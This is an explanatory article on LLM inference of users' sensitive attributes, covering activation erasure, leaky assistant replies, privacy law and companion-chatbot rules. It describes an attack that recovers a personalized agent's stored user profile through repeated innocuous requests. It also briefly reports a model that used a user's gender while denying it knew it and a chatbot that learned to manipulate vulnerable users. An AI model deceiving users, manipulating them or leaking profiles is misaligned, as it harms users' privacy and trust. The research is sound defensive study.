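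Developers can also train a model to decline when someone asks it to guess an attribute. This restricts what the model states, but the model may still use the attribute. For example, one model acted on the user's gender while denying that it knew it. The model must also recognise the request as a problem, and Yan and colleagues point out that requests to infer someone's age or income usually look harmless enough to get an answer.

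### Removing a direction from the activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to remove the information itself. The simplest method is projection. It takes a direction d that carries the attribute, such as the difference between the average activations for men and for women, and subtracts whatever part of the activations h lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here d has a length of 1, and h · d is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a probe. Suppose h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), leaving h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new activations have no component along d, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A probe that uses only this direction now gives the same output for every user.

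Zero may be an unnatural value, though. If activations along d average 5 for men and 3 for women, a model may never have processed a zero there. Karvonen and Marks describe a variant called affine editing, which sets the component to a chosen value instead. In this example, 4 would be sensible. According to Yan, Wu and Le, neutralising attribute directions worked better than instructions against bias in Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring. However, the attributes in that study were explicit and belonged to the job applicant, not the user.

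A new probe trained on the changed activations may still detect the attribute, because several directions can each carry part of it. To address this, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues in *Null It Out* (2020) repeatedly train a linear classifier and project out the direction it uses, training each new classifier on what remains. Each round removes more information from the activations, some of which the model may need for other tasks.

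Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues replaced the repetition with a single formula in *LEACE* (2023). For an attribute with two groups, the method makes the groups' average activations equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the direction that separates the two groups' averages, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to simple projection if the activations already have an average of zero and vary equally in all directions.

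### What linear erasure leaves behind

Once the averages are equal, a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than give everyone the same probability. But the information can remain in a form the probe can't use. Suppose that after erasure, two thirds of women have a value of 1 along some direction, the other third have −2, and all men have 0. Both groups average zero, yet a test for whether the value differs from zero identifies everyone correctly. This test is non-linear because it treats 1 and −2 alike but treats 0, which lies between them, differently. A language model contains many non-linear steps that could do the same.

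Even a linear score can reveal some information about gender. In this example, a randomly chosen woman has a higher value than a randomly chosen man two thirds of the time, so ranking people by the value gives an AUC of 0.67. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that such a ranking can be informative even when the groups have equal averages. Averages that match over all users can also differ among users with the same kind of request, so the paper studies a stricter version that balances the groups within each category of the task.

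*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network as the probe so that it can also remove non-linear traces. It repeatedly adjusts the activations towards the point where the network assigns equal probability to both groups. A different network might still detect traces that this one missed.

All these methods also leave the conversation in the model's input. If researchers erase an attribute at one layer or position, the model may be able to recompute it at another from the user's words.

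### The signal behind the film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le first checked whether a signal inside the models tracked the changes in their recommendations. They tested five models with cues that the user belonged to one of nine groups, one group at a time. The recommendations changed significantly for four to seven of the groups, depending on the model. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed them in all five models, while cues that the user was white didn't change them in any.

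To find where the change arose, the researchers copied activations from the version with cues into a run of the neutral version, one layer at a time. If this shifted the model's next-word probabilities towards those of the version with cues, that layer contributed to the effect. At the most important layers, they measured the distance between the two versions' activations and compared it with the difference in their recommendations.

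The internal difference correlated with the change in the recommended films' plots where the cues had a clear effect. For dialogues with cues that the user was Black, the correlation was 0.49 to 0.82, depending on the model. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Llama 3 8B and cues that the user was Asian. The correlations were mostly weak where the recommendations hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the researchers found where the cues take effect, but the models may have been responding to a subject the user brought up, such as Kwanzaa, without inferring anyone's race. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

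When a dialogue contained cues to two attributes, recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. This may be partly because a list of five films has limited room. Inside the models, both signals were present and roughly additive, which suggested that one might be removed without the other.

### Removing one attribute and sparing another

The researchers averaged the activation differences for each attribute to get a direction, then subtracted it at a few layers while the model wrote its recommendations. They also varied the strength, α:

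h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α to 1 removes the component along d exactly. Many of the paper's largest effects come from setting α to 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. In the earlier example, the component was 2, so it would become 2 − (5 × 2) = −8.

With the best strength for each comparison, the number of tagged films fell significantly in seven of 18 comparisons, but with exact removal it did so in only three. Mistral included 0.85 fewer gender-tagged films per list of five at a strength of 5, but less than 0.05 fewer with exact removal. The best evidence for exact removal comes from Qwen3 8B, which included 0.3 fewer race-tagged films per list in dialogues with cues to race and age. Removing the same amount of a random direction didn't lower the number.

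The researchers then checked whether the other attribute's influence survived. These are five of the seven comparisons with a significant fall, each at its best strength:

| Model | Cues in the dialogue | Direction removed | Change in that attribute's films, per list of five | Change in the other attribute's films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.85 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender and age | Gender | −0.20 | −0.02 |
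| Llama 3 8B | Race and gender | Race | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race and age | Race | −0.65 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender and age | Gender | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Yan, Wu and Le report only three cases in which the removal left the other attribute intact, shown in the first three rows. In Qwen, removing gender had a much larger effect on age-related films than on gender-related ones. The directions for different attributes overlap, so subtracting one also subtracts part of another. Similarly, editing one of Llama's inferences about a user often changed others.

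The paper reports that removal was often more effective than instructions, by a factor of up to 9.2 for Qwen. That figure measures how much the films' plots changed, so it can't show whether they became less stereotypical. When measured by the number of tagged films, removal did better for Qwen, but the plain instruction did better for Llama in four of six comparisons, so a developer would have to test both on their own model.

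Exact removal lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 0.6 percentage points, and removal at a strength of 5 lowered them by at most 2.8 points. The film recommendations changed more, with 76% to 89% staying the same after exact removal but only 39% to 59% at a strength of 5. Some of the lost personalization would have been useful, since a child needs films suitable for children. The researchers present the method as a way to study models, not as a finished product, and they didn't test whether a probe could still recover the attribute after removal.

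### Replies that give the user away

An assistant that books hotels or answers email needs information about its user, so erasing that information would defeat its purpose. The risk is that its messages reveal too much to other people. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the stored memories of ten invented people. Each memory contained everyday facts and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, Judaism or money trouble. Each model then answered a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. Another model was given only the reply and allowed up to three guesses about the user.

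The researchers left out tasks that required the sensitive information, and subtracted the guesses that would have been right without the sensitive records. They generated five replies for each case and counted it as a leak if any one of them gave the attribute away, so the rates for a single reply would be lower. "Stated" means that a reply named the attribute, and "guessed" that the other model could work it out:

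| Assistant | Stated, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% | 41% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 26% | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 19% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34% | 56% | 3% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55% | 61% | 15% | 37% |

The privacy prompt told the assistants to include only the personal details the recipient needed. It nearly eliminated explicit statements in three models and reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the assistants still volunteered revealing requests, such as a small fridge for medication or a return before sundown on Friday. A test that searched only for explicit words such as "diabetes" would have missed most of these leaks.

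More reasoning didn't help GPT-6.1 Sol avoid leaks. With the privacy prompt and a single guess per reply, the leak rate was 25% at low reasoning effort, 21% at medium and 24% at high. Deleting the attribute's name from the stored records also made little difference (20.6% against 21.0%), because the remaining details still led the assistant to make the same revealing requests.

Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires, having another model rewrite the reply, or asking the user before sending anything revealing. They didn't test these remedies. An assistant can also meet some needs more discreetly, for example by asking whether a room has a fridge without mentioning the user's medication.

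An outsider can learn more by sending several requests. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on assistants that keep a profile of their user. The attacker never asks about the profile. Suppose the attacker asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant suggests vegetarian places. The attacker repeats the request, then asks for something different, such as catering, again without mentioning diet. If the assistant chooses vegetarian food each time, the attacker concludes that the user is probably vegetarian.

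Across four sets of tasks and three memory systems, the attack recovered facts from the stored profile with an F1 of 0.62, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. On a smaller sample, it scored 0.65 when it chose each question based on earlier answers, compared with 0.28 when it asked about the same number of questions in a fixed order. The attack also averaged an F1 of 0.50 on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0 after at most three requests. That test used synthetic histories and only 20 facts per service, all of which the services were known to have kept.

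Li and colleagues then tried three defences. One checks whether each reply is appropriate to share, and another considers how the recipient might use it. After 16 follow-up requests, the attack still recovered about 65% as much against the first of these, and about 90% as much against the second, as it did with no defence, because replies that look harmless separately can be revealing together.

The third defence compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without the profile, and withholds choices once they have revealed too much. It reduced the average F1 to 0.19, but the assistant did worse at its tasks than with the defence that considers how the recipient might use the reply. No setting stopped the leaks while keeping the assistant as useful as before, because the choice that reveals a user's diet, for example, is often the one that gets them a meal they can eat.

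### Whoever holds the text can try again

However well these methods work, they restrict only the chatbot they're applied to. Anyone who has a copy of the user's words can give them to another model without those restrictions. For example, a company could erase age from its chatbot's activations and still run a separate age classifier on the same conversation. Deleting only the most obvious clues doesn't prevent this, since models could still guess users' countries from ChatGPT histories that left out their self-descriptions.

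Which method is useful therefore depends on whom the user is worried about:

| Method | Whom or what it can protect against | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting before posting or sending | Strangers, and a chatbot company that receives only the new version | A guesser that finds clues the rewriter missed, or anyone with the original |
| A suffix that triggers refusals | Automated profiling with models on which the suffix works | Deleting the suffix or using another model |
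| Instructions and erasure | Unwanted differences in one model's answers | Traces left in the model, or another model |
| Limits on replies | Outsiders who deal with the assistant | The company that runs the assistant, which already has the data |

A user who wants a chatbot's help without revealing the facts to the company has fewer options. One is to run a model on their own computer. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, which is to hide the real question among decoys. If a user asks for restaurants in Britain, their software encrypts "Britain" so that only the chatbot company can read it. An intermediary groups the request with similar ones from other users and adds versions that name other places. The company answers all of them without knowing who asked what, and the user's software keeps only the answer it needs.

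Answers were about as good as without the protection, but about 5% worse when users first simplified their questions to make them easier to group. Classifiers trained to pick out the real questions scored at most 63%, compared with about 80% when the decoys were chosen at random.

But users have to mark the private details themselves, so the method does little to protect attributes that they don't realise they are revealing. It also requires that the intermediary not collude with the company. Mai and colleagues describe a version with several intermediaries, all of which would have to collude with the company to expose a user.

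None of this helps with messages that a company or a stranger already has. Only rules can restrict what they infer from those messages and what they do with the result.

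## Rules and preferences: what users accept and what companies and laws permit

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The participants ran their exported histories through a program called the Reflective Layer, which listed facts from the messages and then drew inferences that went beyond them. If a user asked for help with a sick note to her manager and mentioned that she could still finish some client work that night, the program might infer that she felt pressure to work while ill. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it.

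The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out to them, and the program added the one it classed as most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated these on five-point scales, then sketched who should have access to what. One person had only a single inference about relationships, so there were 215 inferences in total.

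### What people minded

Most participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman was shaken by an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and a heavy course load, because it brought back the struggle and she hadn't realised how much she had shared.

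Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 inferences they considered wrong (65%), but with only 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9%). Some errors came from text that wasn't about the user. The program took a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and treated a brainstorming session for a course on acting as an interest in acting.

Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (average comfort 1.7) than with intrusive ones they expected (3.2). They saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

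The largest differences concerned who would use the inference. These are average comfort ratings:

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the other recipients. But each question paired a recipient with a use, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers receiving the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising. The difference matters because an AI company can choose the ads itself without sharing any inferences, and the study didn't cover that.

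The participants wanted to correct mistakes, to restrict who could use an accurate inference, and to have some inferences expire when a task ended. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing each new inference with the messages behind it, so the user can accept or reject it. They recognise that constant requests for approval would burden users.

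The sample was small, and its 18 participants were young, very familiar with AI and willing to run their histories through a research program. More private people would probably have declined to take part. The program also showed what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT does infer. The study is therefore better evidence of why people object than of how many do.

### What companies promise

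A company can promise not to infer something about a user, not to store it, or not to use it for a particular purpose. These promises protect users to different degrees, and most controls companies offer apply to storage or use.

The major chatbots let users read and delete stored memories. Deleting "has trouble sleeping" removes the note, but the model can infer the same thing again the next time the user asks about melatonin. A list of memories also leaves out whatever the model infers during a conversation but doesn't store. Showing users that information would require something like the TalkTuner dashboard.

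Advertising gives companies a reason to use what they infer. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see. It excluded several topics from ad targeting, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its planned ads in ChatGPT would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health, or in accounts it predicted belonged to someone under 18. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no ads.

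Meta's and OpenAI's promises restrict how they use information about users, and keeping those promises requires some inference. A company has to identify conversations about mental health to keep ads away from them, and estimate which users are teenagers to avoid showing them ads. Excluding a topic also restricts less than excluding a personal attribute. Someone with depression may ask only about sleep, unpaid bills and easy meals, and an ad system could respond to that combination even if none of the conversations was labelled "health".

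Google came closer to limiting inference in January 2026, when it connected Gemini to users' other Google apps and said that Gemini would aim to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Gemini would still discuss these matters if the user asked. This describes intended behavior, however, and outsiders cannot easily check what Gemini infers without stating it.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

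The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to data that reveal details such as political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Companies may process these data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent. The law would protect chatbot users much less if it covered only what they state outright.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case that didn't involve AI. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

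The CJEU held that publishing data from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. The GDPR's wording was ambiguous. It protects data "revealing" political opinions or religion but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which could suggest that the second group requires a more direct link. The Court noted that the GDPR's own definition of health data includes data that reveal someone's health, and reasoned that excluding indirect disclosures would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

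Inferring someone's sexual orientation from a husband's name is much more reliable than inferring their politics from a complaint about a bus. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* groups the Lithuanian case with two later ones that bear on less certain inferences. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the protection for sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

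On this reading, a stored note that the bus passenger "leans left" would probably count as data about a political opinion, even if the passenger is in fact conservative. Whether the complaint itself counts is less clear. If any text from which a model could guess something sensitive is sensitive data, then nearly every long chat history is sensitive data too. Lawyers raised this question soon after the Lithuanian ruling, as in JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data?* A narrower rule could apply only when a company draws or uses the inference, but this is difficult to defend because the Court said the company's aim doesn't matter.

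The EU has been debating an exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in AI training, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports. The exception would help a developer whose training text mentions people's illnesses. It wouldn't obviously help a company that infers a current user's illness, since the company would be creating the information itself. The European Parliament and the member states also reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that would allow some use of sensitive data to find bias in AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. A company can hardly check whether its chatbot gives women worse advice without knowing or guessing which users are women.

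California's privacy law addresses inferences more directly, treating them as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or psychological tendencies. JD Supra notes that a business should include inferences when a Californian asks for a copy of their data, so the passenger could ask for the "leans left" note. The right is much less useful for an inference that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply, because no record of it remains by the time the request arrives.

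### Emotions from faces and emotions from text

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This and the Act's other bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

That ban doesn't mention biometric data (data about a person's physical features or movements), but elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from such data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* argue that the ban should have the same scope as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and so cover only biometric data. On this reading, the ban covers analysing how someone types, because the rhythm of keystrokes is a movement of the body, but not analysing the sentiment of a written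 text.

Suppose an employer gives staff a chatbot and wants to know who is angry:

| What the system analyses | Whose emotion | Banned under the Commission's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice on a call | Employee | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Employee | Yes |
| The words of typed messages | Employee | No |
| Voice on a call | Customer | No |

The third row fits poorly with the reasons for the ban. The European Commission cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition, its variation between cultures and the weak position of workers and students. All three reasons also apply to text. Models and human readers are both poor at recovering what a writer felt, errors vary with dialect, and employees are in an equally weak position whether a manager reads their typed messages or films their faces.

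The reading could also be challenged. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could decide that the ban on inferring emotions at work covers text too. But a ban that covered ordinary text analysis would also catch a lot of harmless software, such as a tool that warns employees when their own emails sound rude.

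The Act makes the same distinction for lasting traits. It bans systems that use biometric data, such as images of a person's face, to infer that person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inferring someone's politics from a year of conversations, though this is probably more accurate than inferring them from a face.

Some legal limits still apply to text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system may escape the Act's bans and still be unlawful under the GDPR. An employer who infers depression from messages is processing health data, while inferring irritation probably doesn't count as that, although the GDPR's general rules on personal data still apply.

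Another of the Act's bans covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. It applies to text as well as faces. ThePrint, reporting on the guidelines, also lists manipulative designs that push users into large financial commitments as a banned practice. These bans restrict how a company uses what it infers, so it may still work out that a user is poor as long as it doesn't exploit them for it. A user who is lonely, newly bereaved or easily flattered may not fit any of the ban's three categories of vulnerability, and the simulated users whom a chatbot learned to manipulate in the experiment by Williams and colleagues were mainly gullible or dependent. A separate ban on harmful manipulation might protect such people, but it too depends on showing significant harm.

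### Rules that require detection

Other laws make companies look for vulnerable users. Since January 2026, California has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and respond to such expressions.

Both laws concern what a user expresses, so they mainly require a company to recognise when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. They don't clearly require it to infer such thoughts from months of shorter, sadder messages. California's extra protections for children apply to users the company knows are minors, which gives it little reason to find out whether a user is one.

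China's rules on "human-like" AI services go further. They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. The December 2025 draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would require providers to be able to recognise users' states and to assess their emotions and their dependence on the product. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that providers would have to protect users' privacy while doing this.

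The final measures came into force on 15 July 2026, as the Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. A Japanese law firm's full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the explicit duty to assess everyone's emotions and dependence has gone. Several narrower duties replaced it:

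| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme swings in mood | Produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or serious financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| A tendency to over-dependence | Display a prominent reminder that the messages come from an AI |
| A user who is a minor | Switch to a special mode for minors |

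The measures also require a provider to identify risks to users promptly and to be able to warn of over-dependence, so it still needs some way of inferring both and can't avoid the first three duties by not assessing users. The change does reduce the pressure to score every user all the time. The final text also relies more on disclosure, because providers must ask all users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact, while the draft required such contacts only for minors and older people.

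Privacy protections, however, became weaker. The draft barred providers from training models on any of a user's conversations without separate consent, but the final version bars this only for sensitive personal information. Providers still may not give conversations to third parties unless the law allows it or the user clearly agrees.

The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. Someone who confides in both a companion app and a work assistant could therefore be subject to monitoring in the app but not in the assistant.

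The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental state. This would protect a depressed 30-year-old, whom the special rules for children and older people do not cover. It would also require providers to identify which users are depressed, and the clinical comparisons suggest they would make many errors.

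Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the laws in New York and California. In Xin's account, the American approach lets adults decide what relationship they have with an AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable to the relationship itself. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* makes a similar contrast and reports that China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas on the day the measures took effect. A company can end millions of relationships instead of monitoring them, which is hard on the users who valued them.

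### One inference, two uses

Taken together, these rules allow or require an inference for one purpose and restrict it for another:

| Inference | Purpose that a rule allows or requires | Purpose that a rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| The user is over-dependent | Reminding them that they are talking to an AI (China) | Encouraging the dependence (China) |
| The user is suicidal | Referring them to a crisis service (California, New York) | Any use without a valid exception for health data (EU) |
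| The user is poor | Working out which benefits they can claim (not banned in the EU) | Exploiting their poverty in a seriously harmful way (EU) |
| A worker is stressed, judged from biometric data | Preventing accidents with dangerous machines (EU) | Assessing their performance (EU) |

A ban on inference would therefore remove protections along with abuses. The remaining option is to limit what inferences may be used for, as the Commission's guidelines do for workers. An employer may measure stress where a lapse in concentration could kill someone, but may use the result only for safety.

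Such a limit is easiest to enforce when the inference is a separate piece of data. If a detector gives each user a risk score, the company can store the scores apart from its advertising system, record every program that reads them and delete them after a few days. An inspector can then check the records. The company could falsify them, but only through deliberate fraud by people who might later disclose it.

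Records are much less useful when a single model both infers the attribute and acts on it. The manipulative chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, inferred vulnerability itself instead of looking up a score. An inspector searching for a forbidden transfer of data would have found nothing, because the information never left the model.

Regulators could instead test how the service treats people. Suppose an auditor creates 1,000 accounts whose messages suggest distress and 1,000 that discuss the same subjects without distress, such as accounts of nurses asking about their patients' insomnia. The service shows ads for expensive loans to 14% of the first group and 10% of the second. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 accounts in each group, the margin would be about 9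 points, and chance could easily explain the same difference.

The test needs matched subjects because a conversation's topic can change a model's answers far more than the user's identity does. Even with good matching, the test wouldn't show whether a difference came from a stored score, the model's activations or a few telltale words. If a rule banned using an inference, the company could therefore argue that it had inferred nothing. That defense wouldn't work against a rule that banned targeting distressed people with ads for expensive loans, because the auditor would only have to show whom the ads reached.

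Penalties affect whether a company takes either kind of rule seriously. The highest fine under China's new measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins. That is very little for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for misusing sensitive data. Even a fine of that size deters misuse only if someone is likely to detect it, and the companies hold most of the evidence.
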